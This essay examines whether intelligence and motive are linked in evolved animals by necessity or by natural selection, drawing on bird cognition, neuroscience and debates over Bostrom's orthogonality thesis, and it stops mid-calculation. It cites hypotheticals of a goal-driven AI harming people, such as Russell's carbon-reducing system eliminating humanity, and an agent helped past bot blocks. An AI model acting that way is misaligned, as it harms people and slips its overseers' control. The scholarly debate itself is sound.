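# Why intelligence and motive occur together in evolved animals: constraint or contingency

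## Intelligence, final goals and the two readings of their link in animals

Every animal that people count as intelligent also has drives. Crows, rats, apes and octopuses remember, predict and work out how to get what they want. They also get hungry, fear predators and seek mates, and many care for their young. One explanation is that thinking cannot exist without particular ends, so any mind able to plan would have to want some of the things animals want. Another is that thinking could serve almost any end, and animals want similar things because natural selection built all of them and kept only the thinking that helped them survive and breed. Which explanation is right matters for the orthogonality thesis, a claim about artificial minds which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

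### Memory in the service of hunger

The western scrub jay, a North American relative of the crow, hides surplus food and comes back for it later. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, recount the 1998 experiment that brought the bird to psychologists' attention. A jay hid either wax-moth larvae or peanuts in an ice-cube tray, hid the other food in a second tray 120 hours later, and could search both trays four hours after that. Jays prefer larvae, but in training these birds had found that larvae were still good after four hours and rotten after 124, while peanuts lasted. For the test, the experimenters emptied both trays so that only memory could guide the search. The jays went to the larvae tray if they had hidden the larvae four hours earlier, and to the peanut tray if they had hidden the larvae 124 hours earlier. Birds that had never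 come across rotten larvae did not switch to the peanut tray. To search this way, a jay has to combine what it hid, where, and how long ago. It has to do this when it searches, because it could not know when hiding the food how long the wait would be.

Jays use this memory to find the food they currently want. *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* (Clayton, Emery and Dickinson, 2006) reviews an experiment in which jays hid peanuts in one tray and dog kibble in another. Just before the jays searched, the experimenters fed them enough of one food, in powdered form, to reduce their appetite for it. The jays then searched mostly where they had hidden the other food. They still knew where both foods were, but the feeding had changed which one they wanted. This dependence on appetite also makes the memory hard to test, because experimenters can observe it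 only when a jay cares about the food. In a newer experiment by Worsfold and colleagues, only four of the eleven jays completed both tests, because the rest would not hide both foods, stopped hiding food altogether or took no interest.

Whether jays also plan for the next day is less settled. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, describe an earlier experiment in which scrub jays spent six days learning that one compartment offered breakfast and another did not. Given food to hide that evening, they put more of it in the compartment without breakfast. The birds may have been planning for a hungry morning, but a tendency to spread food evenly over many places would produce the same result, and would also protect their stores against thieves. Amodio and colleagues tested both explanations with nine Eurasian jays,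 a related species, and the results fitted neither. The birds spread their food about equally over the available sites. The jays therefore provide strong evidence of flexible memory and weaker evidence of overnight foresight, and the foresight in dispute concerns food.

No known species plans without having drives. In *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, Adolphs (2026) finds behaviours caused by emotional states throughout the vertebrates and invertebrates, meaning states that coordinate behaviour, whether or not the animal feels anything. An octopus, whose nervous system can have about as many cells as a ferret's, inflates itself at a threat, jets away behind a cloud of ink if the danger is close, and may camouflage itself if it only expects danger. Essentially all animals face predators and compete with their own kind for resources. Hunger and thirst are also drives, though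 Adolphs classes them separately because they concern the state of the body and not an object outside it.

### Intelligence, goals, drives and fitness

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition assumes little about ends, which Bostrom illustrates with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man might skilfully arrange to have all his painful dental work done on Tuesdays. Parfit thought his preference irrational, but he may still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense, since he finds excellent means to a strange end. This matters here because a definition that required sensible ends would decide by wording alone whether intelligence needs particular ends.

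A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. When a hungry jay flies to a tray to get a larva, reaching the tray is instrumental and eating is final. Neuroscientists make a similar distinction between learned and unlearned rewards. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, estimates that animals have about a hundred unlearned rewards and punishers, each specified by different genes, such as a sweet taste, a pleasant touch or pain. Other things become rewarding only because the animal has learned to associate them with one of these, as it associates the sight of a fruit with its taste. The unlearned rewards are the nearest thing in an animal's brain to a list of final goals. Some actions don't aim at a final goal, because long practice can turn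 an action into a habit that a familiar stimulus sets off even when the animal no longer wants the result.

A drive is a built-in motivational state, such as hunger or fear, that pushes an animal towards some outcomes and away from others. The 2024 paper *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* starts from the classic account, in which a bodily quantity departs from its set point and this creates a drive that leads the animal to eat. The paper's experiments trace need and motivation to separate groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, so the two are distinct even within a single drive. Drives supply final goals and also determine which of them counts most at a given moment. As an animal eats its fill of one food, the reward value of that food falls while others keep theirs. Rolls points out that this benefits the animal,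 because it moves on and takes in a wider range of nutrients. The same effect led the jays fed on powdered peanuts to look for kibble.

"Drive" has another use in writing about AI. Stephen Omohundro used "basic drives" for tendencies that advanced systems would show unless someone counteracted them. Bostrom considers the word misleading for goals that an agent adopts as means to other goals. For example, most adults have good reason to file a tax return, but they don't have a drive to do it.

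Fitness is an organism's expected success in passing on its genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology treat it as a probabilistic disposition, so a very fit animal may by bad luck leave no young, just as a fragile glass may never break. Fitness also depends on more than the average number of offspring. Suppose that animals of one type each leave two offspring every year, while those of another type leave one and three in alternate years, and that parents die after breeding. Both types average two a year, but over two years the steady type multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4 and the fluctuating type by 1 × 3 = 3, so the steady type takes over. An animal can taste sugar and see a hawk, but it has no sense organ that detects fitness.

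### Having drives that tracked fitness is not wanting fitness

Animals pursue states such as a full stomach or a safe distance from a predator, rather than fitness itself. Some mechanisms in an animal's brain seek goals, in that they represent a state of the world and adjust behaviour until that state comes about. Natural selection spread these mechanisms because, in the environments of the animal's ancestors, pursuing such states tended to lead to descendants. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, trace the mistaken belief that animals try to maximise fitness to a resemblance between these mechanisms and selection. Selection also works by a kind of feedback, since designs that reproduce more become more common, so people confuse the two and attribute evolution's "goal" to the animal.

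Some biologists wrote as if animals had the larger goal themselves. Tooby and Cosmides quote Robin Dunbar's 1988 suggestion that the varied social strategies within a species all express a single deep rule, such as maximising the number of offspring reared. They accept that such talk can help in building models but deny that it describes the animal. When an animal's behaviour does suit its present circumstances, it does so because past selection shaped the animal's mechanisms and the present still resembles the past in the ways those mechanisms depend on.

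The two views can be told apart in cases where behaviour does not resemble the pursuit of fitness. If human taste aimed at fitness, as the LessWrong entry *Adaptation executors* observes, people on a diet with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Their tastes do not change this way, because calories were scarce when those tastes evolved. Scrub jays will hide stones when they have no suitable food, which Clayton and colleagues take as a sign that the urge to hide things is inborn and compulsive. A bird that wanted descendants, or just a meal next week, would have no obvious reason to hide a stone.

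Selection gave animals a collection of drives, each of which tracked fitness well enough in the past. Animals seem not to have a general wish to reproduce, so an explanation of why intelligence and motive occur together only has to account for these separate drives.

### The orthogonality thesis and its two versions

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with every possible agent a point on the graph. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He allows some exceptions, such as a very simple system that may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, or an intelligent mind that badly wants to be stupid, can alter itself, and so might not stay intelligent for long. Otherwise, he holds, an artificial mind could be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand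 on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi, or making paperclips.

The possibility version of the thesis is only that such combinations could exist. If a sand-counter could exist in principle, this version holds for that goal, even if building one would be absurdly difficult and nobody ever does. Bostrom formulates the thesis this way, and he adds in a note that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice.

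The likelihood version is the claim that, among the systems people will actually build, high intelligence does little to narrow which final goals they have. If this is true, an inspector who learns only that a newly built system plans better than any human still knows very little about its final goals.

An argument for the possibility version does not establish the likelihood version, because the first can be true and the second false. Suppose that every practical method of building a very capable planner also gave it a final goal of keeping itself running. Sand-counters without that goal would remain possible, but none would appear, and the inspector could infer from a system's intelligence alone that it had the goal. Bostrom remarks that an AI with a simple goal like making paperclips would be easier to create than one with human values. That is a claim about which goals people are likely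 to produce, and it rests on how hard the goals are to build, not on intelligence.

### Constraint and contingency

Bostrom also compares an imagined alien with an imagined artificial mind. The alien evolved, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, air, temperature, injury, predators and offspring. He says the artificial mind need not care about any of these at all. Whether he is right depends on why animals care about them.

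According to the constraint reading, intelligence and certain ends go together in animals because intelligence cannot exist without those ends, so no possible process, including evolution and engineering, could produce one without the other. According to the contingency reading, they go together because natural selection built every animal mind and kept only cognition that served fitness. A mind from another source could then be just as intelligent and have quite different ends. The case for constraint starts from what thinking requires and the case for contingency from what selection would have favored, but on either reading we would expect any ordinary animal to have both intelligence and drives.

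The constraint reading comes in three strengths, which differ in the ends they count as necessary. The weak form says that intelligence needs some final goal, whatever it may be. The middle form says that it needs self-maintenance among its final goals. The strong form says that it needs a whole set of ends like those of living things. A highly intelligent paperclip-making agent shows how far apart they are:

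| Highly intelligent agent | Weak | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no final goal at all | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Wants only paperclips for their own sake | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Wants paperclips and its own upkeep for their own sake | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Wants paperclips as well as nourishment, safety and the other ends of a living thing | Possible | Possible | Possible |

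The weak form is compatible with Bostrom's paperclip maker, which already has a final goal. The middle form is easy to confuse with instrumental convergence, Bostrom's claim that agents with very different final goals would share certain means, such as staying in existence and gaining resources. A pure paperclip maker would protect itself under most conditions, because it could make no more paperclips if it were gone. But it would protect itself only as a means, and would stop when this was no longer useful. Suppose the last available steel is in the agent's own body. An agent that wants only paperclips would have itself melted down, but one that also values its own upkeep as an end in itself might refuse. On the middle form, every intelligent agent is of the second sort. On the strong form, even that agent is too unlike an animal to be intelligent. An intelligent mind would need something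 like hunger and fear, and paperclips could be at most one of its many interests.

Biologists use "contingency" in two senses, which Beatty (2006), in *Replaying Life's Tape*, separates as unpredictability and causal dependence. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, contrasts chance, where the same initial state can lead to different outcomes, with history, where different initial states can lead to different outcomes even under similar pressures. The contingency reading needs only dependence, so it does not claim that the link between intelligence and motive is an accident. It extends dependence from the starting point of evolution to the kind of process that does the building. Pebbles on a surf beach are reliably smooth because waves will round almost any stone in time, but their smoothness still depends on the waves, and stone from a quarry can be jagged.

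Natural selection may link intelligence and motive as reliably as a constraint would. If life began separately on a thousand planets, and every intelligent species that evolved there was hungry, wary and attached to its young, the contingency reading could still be true, because natural selection would have produced all of them. The reading requires only that a mind produced in some other way would not have to want the same things.

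## The case that thinking requires particular ends

Natural selection would explain why every thinking animal wants things, so a defender of the constraint reading has to find something in thinking itself that would give similar wants to a mind with a different origin. Most attempts start from what it takes to be alive. The fullest recent statement is Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which begins with how a cell stays alive and ends by rejecting Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

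### From staying alive to good and bad

A thirsty animal will walk a long way to find water, and a plant will send its roots deeper, but a river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself. Heylighen traces this difference to autopoiesis (from the Greek for "self-production"), the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's term for the way a living system keeps making its own parts. A cell constantly rebuilds its proteins and membranes, so it must take in food or sunlight, extract energy and material, and get rid of the waste. If this process stops, the cell dies. A flame or a hurricane also lasts only while energy flows through it, but something outside drives that flow, whereas an organism has to keep it going by its own activity.

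Because of this, some things in an organism's surroundings help it continue and others threaten it. Heylighen takes this division into good and bad to be the origin of value. The division does not require a brain. Even the simplest cell has a membrane that lets some molecules in and keeps others out, and a swimming bacterium changes direction when food becomes scarcer or poison more concentrated.

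Natural selection also sorts good actions from bad, but by killing the animals that choose badly. Evolved animals have internal mechanisms that stand in for selection by rejecting bad actions earlier. The psychologist Donald Campbell called these mechanisms vicarious selectors. Bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. These mechanisms are fallible, since some sweet fruit is poisonous, but selection removes animals whose mechanisms go wrong systematically. Mechanisms that evolved later tend to reject bad actions further in advance. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, while an animal that can see the bush and anticipate the pain will walk round it.

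If minds developed this way, value shaped perception and learning from the start. In Heylighen's account, vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background, rather than producing a neutral picture for another faculty to rate. A foul taste is partly a prediction that the food will make the animal ill. *Shared worlds, shared minds* argues that organisms build their models of the world while surviving and meeting their needs, whereas current generative AI systems learn theirs passively.

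All this describes living things, and extending it to everything that thinks requires a further premise. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* distinguishes two easily confused claims. The first is that life and mind form a continuum, so that minds have an enriched version of the organisation found in all living things. The second is that mind is life. Only the second rules out artificial minds, such as a planner with no metabolism, and according to the paper, many cognitive scientists will probably find it far too restrictive.

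Even for living things, autopoiesis (self-production) does not explain all the ends that animals have. It explains why an organism would seek food and avoid injury. But a bird that goes hungry to feed its chicks is not maintaining its own body, and its behaviour has to be explained by selection over generations. A bacterium that swims towards sugar also need not be pursuing its own survival, just as animals have drives that tracked fitness without wanting fitness itself. Autopoiesis alone therefore does not establish the middle form of constraint, which requires self-maintenance to be a final goal.

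Vicarious selectors fit the contingency reading at least as well. They stand in for natural selection, so they explain the values of evolved organisms. A mind that did not evolve would still need ways to reject bad options early, but "bad" could mean bad for making paperclips. Its perception could be as selective as an animal's but pick out wire instead of predators.

### The relevance argument

Heylighen's other argument would apply to any mind, whatever its origin. A planner that built a complete and neutral model of its situation, worked out the consequences of everything it could do, and only then consulted its goal would have too many possibilities to examine. In a chess example that Heylighen credits to the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and colleagues, a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game has about 60 turns. That makes 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible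 sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Heylighen's own example is a 500-word answer with each word drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, which allows 10^2000 possible answers. Faster computers hardly help, because a machine 30 times as fast could look only one turn further ahead in chess.

AI researchers call this difficulty the frame problem: a planner cannot examine every sequence of events that might be relevant, so it must ignore most of them without examining them first. A player who considered only three promising moves per turn would still face about 4 × 10^28 sequences over a whole game. Considering 30 moves per turn but looking only four turns ahead reduces the number to 30^4, or 810,000, but the game is usually unfinished by then, so the player must judge which positions are promising. Heylighen makes the same point about hill-climbing, a general search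 method that keeps moving to whichever nearby option looks better. It works only if the searcher can already judge whether a step goes in the right direction.

He concludes that values filter which possibilities a mind considers at all. A mind that kept its knowledge separate from its values would be overwhelmed by the possibilities. He therefore holds that the orthogonality thesis fails for real intelligence, which "cannot exist without some in-built valuation mechanism".

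The arithmetic is right and applies to every planner. But "value" here covers both final and instrumental goals. A chess player may like to control the centre of the board because it helps to win. That preference is an estimate of how much a position contributes to a goal, and the relevance argument shows that a capable planner needs a great many such estimates. The planner also needs a goal for them to serve, but the argument doesn't determine what that goal must be, so it supports only the weak form of constraint. Bostrom's paperclip maker could have knowledge and values thoroughly mixed and still have paperclips as its final goal.

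Heylighen makes the stronger claim that no single overriding goal could guide an intelligent agent. Organisms have many selectors that respond to different circumstances, and the conflicts between them limit extreme solutions. A paperclip maker that set out to eliminate every possible obstacle would have to consider an endless list of them, including hurricanes, rust, termites and sunspots. It would need a strategy for each, and the strategies would interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal to stop termites would create a rust problem.

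This is a good objection to an agent that insists on the best possible plan, but Bostrom's thesis requires only a highly skilled agent, which could prepare for the most likely problems as a human factory manager does. Although animals have many selectors, Heylighen describes them all as proxies for fitness, so a single standard of success, applied for long enough, can evidently produce a rich set of filters.

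Selection for fitness produced animals with separate drives. Training a system to make paperclips might similarly produce one that wants various things that went along with paperclips during training, which would make a pure paperclip maker hard but not impossible to produce.

### Relevance, mortality and new uses for things

Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues argue for something close to the middle form in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). Relevance realization is their term for how an organism works out what matters in its situation. A feature matters only in relation to a goal, so nothing would be relevant to an agent that wanted nothing. They argue that an organism's first and most basic goal is to keep producing itself, and that true motivation comes from being fragile and mortal, so a system that cannot perish or suffer damage has no reason to act. *Artificial intelligence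 is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) applies this to machines and concludes that an algorithm cannot want or need anything because it is not alive.

The claim that relevance requires goals is only the weak form again. To reach the middle form, Jaeger and colleagues must also claim that goals require mortality. They defend this by distinguishing goals that arise within a system from goals that somebody imposes on it. A chess program, for example, tries to win only because its programmers set it up to. But Bostrom's definition of intelligence does not depend on where a goal comes from. Jaeger and colleagues accept that people can give a system motivation that mimics some aspects of the internal kind. If a system with such motivation planned as well as an animal, it would be a counterexample to the middle form, even if we refused to call its motivation true wanting.

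Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue from the ability to improvise. They describe organisms as Kantian wholes, beings whose parts exist for the whole and by means of it. Such beings have needs, which enable them to discover new uses for things. An engine block is made to drive a car, but someone could also use it as a tractor chassis, as a paperweight, or to crack coconuts. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, or deduce from its use as a paperweight that it can also crack coconuts.

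Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it currently uses as a paperweight. By moving at random, the robot might hit the block and register that the block is hard and sharp. But it has no way to know that the block's hardness matters and its movement to the left does not. If the solution takes several steps, the early ones may not look like progress. They conclude that the robot could succeed only by luck, or because its programmers had already supplied the relevant categories.

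Part of this conclusion comes from a definition. Roli and colleagues count setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence, so a system that pursues only the goals it is given must fall short, however well it plans. The rest is a claim about what algorithms can discover, and AI's results in mathematics have weakened it. Mathematics is one of their main examples, and they say that discovery there depends on insights that are not algorithmic. But Heylighen notes that by August 2026 AI had achieved impressive results in proving and disproving mathematical conjectures. Either such proofs don't need this kind of insight, or algorithms are capable of it.

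### Learning a filter for any goal

If a system could learn a relevance filter for any goal, the need for a filter would not favour particular ends. Game-playing programs suggest that this is possible. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, point to programs that reached superhuman strength in chess and Go through trial and error. Such a program starts with the rules and a way of scoring finished games, and it needs no hunger, fear or concern for its own upkeep. By playing a great many games, it learns which unfinished positions tend to lead to wins, and it then concentrates its search on moves that lead to them. It therefore examines only a minute fraction of the 4 × 10^88 sequences that it, like any other player, faces.

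The same method would work for a different goal. If the programmers rewarded the program for losing all its pieces as fast as possible, it would learn to prefer positions that ordinary players try to avoid. *Realize What Matters* (2026) similarly stresses that relevance depends on the task. It translates the theory of relevance realization into computational principles for organising large amounts of information.

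Supporters of the constraint reading can reply that chess is a closed domain. Jaeger and colleagues develop this point most fully, as a contrast between small and large worlds. In a small world like chess, someone has defined the pieces, the legal moves and the winning condition in advance. Organisms live in a large world, where nobody can list everything that might matter and where what matters changes with the situation. Rules of thumb do not solve this problem, because an agent must already know which features of a situation are relevant to recognise which rule fits it. If the agent searches for the relevant features, it must first decide what to search among, which raises the same problem again. Roli and colleagues add that every learning program depends on a measure of success that its designers chose.

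A chess game ends with a clear result, and a program can play millions of games quickly. An agent that deals with people, markets or the weather gets slower and less certain feedback, so a good filter for an unusual goal may be much harder to learn there.

But the regress would affect organisms too, and they avoid it. Jaeger and colleagues explain that a bacterium can tell food from poison because of trial and error among its ancestors. If that history can stop the regress for a bacterium, it is not clear why a history of training could not do so for a machine. They answer that an organism's goals, actions and opportunities continually create one another, in a process that no algorithm can capture completely. They accept that algorithms can approximate this process, but do not show how closely. *Closing the Loop* (2024), which is sympathetic to their account of life, objects that they consider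 only conventional computers and Turing machines and ignore unconventional forms of computation that might learn as living systems do. Even a proof that no algorithm can cope with a large world would be about how minds must work, and would not by itself show that whatever does cope must value its own survival.

Heylighen's view of language models also counts against the reply. He thinks they are intelligent and can handle open-ended questions without any drive to survive, although he attributes this to the human values they have absorbed from text. His defence of the relevance argument, the most recent full one, is therefore not a defence of the middle form.

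Open domains make filters harder to learn, but they do not seem to tie those filters to particular ends. Much of the knowledge a planner needs in the open world would serve many goals. Someone who knows that metal is hard and rusts can use this to crack coconuts, build boats or make paperclips. The closed-domain reply therefore gives a reason to expect difficulty with some goals, but the relevance argument still supports only the weak form.

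### Intelligence as an integrated system

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) bases her objection to orthogonality on psychology and neuroscience. She describes four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI, the last of which is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. She counters it with research suggesting that the neural structures that control thinking are richly linked to those that control sensing and movement, and that many abstract concepts rest on models of the body. She concludes that human intelligence seems to be "a strongly integrated system" whose closely connected parts include emotions, desires, a sense of self, autonomy and common sense. In her view, nothing known about the mind supports the idea that pure rationality can be separated from the emotions and cultural biases that shape people's thinking and objectives. Some, including the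 neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, also hold that emotion is necessary for sound choice. In Ma and Narayanan's summary of Damasio's theory, rationality depends on the body's regulation of itself.

Mitchell criticises Bostrom's paperclip maker and a similar example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell imagines a superintelligent climate system that is given the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to do it by reducing the human population to zero. To Mitchell, such examples seem to assume that a system could be superintelligent yet lack basic common sense. That criticism would be fair if the system had failed to understand what people wanted, but it might understand that people want to live and still pursue the lower carbon dioxide level, because it can know what people value without valuing it. Common sense as knowledge is part of intelligence, but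 caring about people is a further goal, and Bostrom and Mitchell disagree about whether intelligence brings that goal with it.

The strong form of constraint would be true if no intelligent mind could exist without the full set of attributes. The evidence, however, comes from humans, whose thinking and feeling evolved together in the same bodies, so we would expect close integration under either constraint or contingency. Favouring constraint would require evidence that the attributes cannot be separated in a mind of another design, and studies of human brains and concepts do not test that. Mitchell, who is also cautious, writes that it is not at all clear that these attributes can be separated, and she lists how far they can be disentangled as an open question.

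### Motivation without a living body

Ma and Narayanan take a position between the two readings. They agree with the constraint reading that intelligence needs motivation, but they deny that it needs a physical body, living or not. They start with five established definitions of intelligence and extract four properties that together satisfy all five: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They then ask what each property requires.

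Prediction requires less than motivation or understanding causes. A system can learn to continue a text from statistical patterns alone, but a system that only predicts does not rank any state of affairs above another. Motivation requires such a ranking, and the ranking has to be about something. Ma and Narayanan therefore argue that motivation requires grounding, which gives symbols consistent meanings by connecting them to things outside the symbols. They distinguish grounding from embodiment, which is presence in physical space. An agent also has to act and observe what changes to understand causes, but its environment could be entirely digital.

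Ma and Narayanan's example is a software agent on a server that can browse the internet, store files and write its own tools. A person asks it to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. The agent looks for work it can sell, such as fixing code or processing data, compares what each kind of work earns, and does more of what pays best. A human helper transfers money and gets the agent past websites that block bots, but contributes no ideas. Ma and Narayanan assume that computing power and energy are essentially free, so the agent doesn't have to pay to keep running. Nothing in the example requires the agent to value its own continued existence as an end.

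They also offer an explanation of why intelligence and self-maintenance are linked in animals even though, in their view, thought does not require self-maintenance. Survival, they argue, is "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" in a world that keeps changing, and animals need intelligence because the task is hard. A different goal could also require intelligence if both the goal and the environment were complex enough.

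The money-making agent is a thought experiment that Ma and Narayanan say would succeed if implemented optimally, so it illustrates their position more than it tests it. Their claim that intelligence needs motivation is also partly a matter of definition, since motivation is one of the four properties they start from. Bostrom's definition nearly includes motivation too, because a system cannot find means without some end for them to serve. The weak form is therefore easy to accept, but the middle and strong forms need an independent argument.

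Definitions also explain much of why Ma and Narayanan disagree with Roli and colleagues. Ma and Narayanan consider creating new goals autonomously a human trait that intelligence does not require. In their view, an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. Roli and colleagues would not call such a system generally intelligent. Physical embodiment may still matter in practice. Ma and Narayanan concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build.

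## The case that natural selection kept only minds that served fitness

If thought does not need self-maintenance, there must be another reason why every thinking animal works to keep itself alive. On the contingency reading, brains use so much energy that a lineage could keep a better one only if it changed the animals' behavior in ways that left more descendants. The intelligence that lasted therefore helped with eating, escaping, mating and rearing young. The best-known proponents of this view agree about where animal motives came from but disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is.

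### Evolved minds as a small sample

Bostrom argues that human minds are much alike. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different minds, but their brains had the same layers, types of neuron and chemical transmitters. Examples like these come from a tight cluster, so they are a poor guide to how far minds can differ. Bostrom's evolved alien would lie outside the cluster but might share more with us than a concern for food and safety. If it came from a social species, it might feel loyalty to its group, resent free-riders and care about its reputation. Humans also often seem to value their own survival for its own sake, but designers could build an artificial agent that places no final value on it.

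In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) explains why evolved minds would resemble one another. He imagines an adaptation that needs ten genes, each of which half the population carries. Only 1 individual in 1,024 (2^10) would have all ten, so the complete adaptation would almost never appear. Complex machinery therefore has to evolve in steps, with each new gene spreading once the genes it depends on are common, and it ends up in nearly every member of the species. Evolution also conserves old parts that newer parts depend on. A mutation in one of the genes that lay out the body can produce a fruit fly embryo without a head, and many of these genes are still the same in flies and humans.

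Drives may have become fixed in a similar way. If planning evolved in animals that already had hunger and fear, it could have come to depend on those drives, and an animal that lost them might also lose its ability to plan. That would explain the close integration of thought and emotion that Mitchell describes, without implying that a planner built another way would need hunger.

Yudkowsky pictures a huge map of possible minds, with all humans in a tiny circle and all biological life in a slightly larger one. He suggests that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. The map illustrates the contingency reading but does not support it, because nobody has surveyed the area outside the circles. Even if the designs there vary greatly, all the highly intelligent ones could still share some goal.

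### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker applies this argument to ambition. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and considers the goals "extraneous to the intelligence itself". A device that predicts epidemics has no need to attract a mate or avoid rotting meat. Despots exist, in his view, because natural selection shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. In a later Quillette interview, *Steven Pinker* (2018), he describes intelligence and the will to power as "two traits that just happened to come bundled in Homo sapiens". He immediately attributes this to natural selection, although "just happened" suggests an accident.

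Pinker does not always keep intelligence and goals separate. In the same interview he argues that a system that pursued paperclips and was oblivious to every other goal, such as not turning people into paperclips, would be artificially stupid. But if goals are extraneous to intelligence, a narrow goal cannot make a system stupid. The remark is easier to defend as a prediction, which Pinker also makes, that no technologically sophisticated society would build such a system and give it power. That prediction bears on the likelihood version of orthogonality but not on the possibility version.

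The fullest popular statement of this view is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They compare intelligence to horns or claws, which can help an animal dominate others but do not make it want to. They suggest that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate because intelligence was key to social dominance, and so to reproduction, among our primate ancestors. If we had evolved from elephants, we might associate intelligence with cooperation instead. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, although competing males sometimes fight over them.

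Male and female elephants belong to the same highly intelligent species but differ in how much they compete for rank, which is good evidence that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. But LeCun and Zador also claim that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled", and the elephants do not support that, since both sexes eat, avoid danger and try to stay alive. Their argument for this larger claim is that AI never went through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct. The strength of that argument depends on whether selection explains why thinking animals have the goals they have.

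### What a brain costs

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kg, which is 2% of a 70 kg body. According to the review *Synapses*, it uses about 49 of the 250 millilitres of oxygen that a resting adult consumes each minute, or nearly 20%. Per kilogram, that is about 12 times the rate of the rest of the body. Muscle uses the same share of the oxygen but makes up 40% of the body's weight. Some neurons are always firing, so the brain keeps using oxygen even when there is no problem to solve.

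Other animals spend a smaller share of their energy on their brains than humans do. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives 19 to 24% of resting energy for adult humans and 9 to 13% for chimpanzees. *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism* gives 8% for mice, 13% for monkeys and 20 to 25% for humans, although the brain is only 2 to 3% of body mass in all three. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* has lower estimates for animals, at 3 to 4% for most mammals and about 8% for monkeys and apes. It also reports that the brain takes roughly 87% of a human newborn's resting energy and 44% of a five-year-old's. Parents therefore have to supply this energy for years before the child's brain can do much planning.

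These figures cover the whole brain, which also controls breathing and movement, so they overstate the burden of intelligence. Breeding experiments isolate that burden better, because researchers change learning or brain size within a species and record what else changes. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki (2003) bred fruit flies from the individuals that best remembered which of two foods had earlier tasted of bitter quinine. The descendants learned better, but as larvae they competed less well for scarce food. The trade-off also appears when experimenters select for something else. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that young flies from long-lived lines learned almost 40% less well than others, a difference that disappeared with age. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that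 fly populations that adapted to a poor diet over generations also became worse at learning.

Similarly, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported in 2013 that guppies from large-brained lines had smaller guts and produced fewer young. Gut tissue also uses a lot of energy, so a fish may support a bigger brain partly by growing a smaller gut. *Large brains, short life* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm, 2019) compared lines whose relative brain size differed by 12%. In tanks without predators or other hardships, the large-brained fish had lifespans 22% shorter. However, *The quick are the dead*, which summarizes this research, reports that large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones when they shared their water with predators.

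*The quick are the dead* also reports that pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild than quick ones. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not measure how much energy the birds used for learning. The review *Nematode mind* warns that learning and lifespan may be negatively related for reasons other than competition for limited energy, such as a single gene that affects both. A capacity that lowers reproduction will become rarer whatever the reason, but the reason affects how widely the argument applies. If better learning shortened the flies' lives only through side effects of particular genes, the same ability might evolve without shortening their lives as much.

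### How an unused capacity disappears

Natural selection removes a useless capacity that reduces reproduction even slightly. Suppose that half the birds in a large population have an ability to plan that never changes what they do, and that their young inherit it. Because of the extra brain tissue, they leave 99 young for every 100 that other birds leave. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.99 each generation, so after *n* generations it is 0.99^*n*.

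The odds halve when 0.99^*n* = 1/2, which gives *n* = ln 2 / (−ln 0.99), or about 69 generations. A frequency of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99, and reaching it takes ln 99 / (−ln 0.99), or about 457 generations. For birds that breed at one year old, that is less than five centuries. The same calculation works for other costs:

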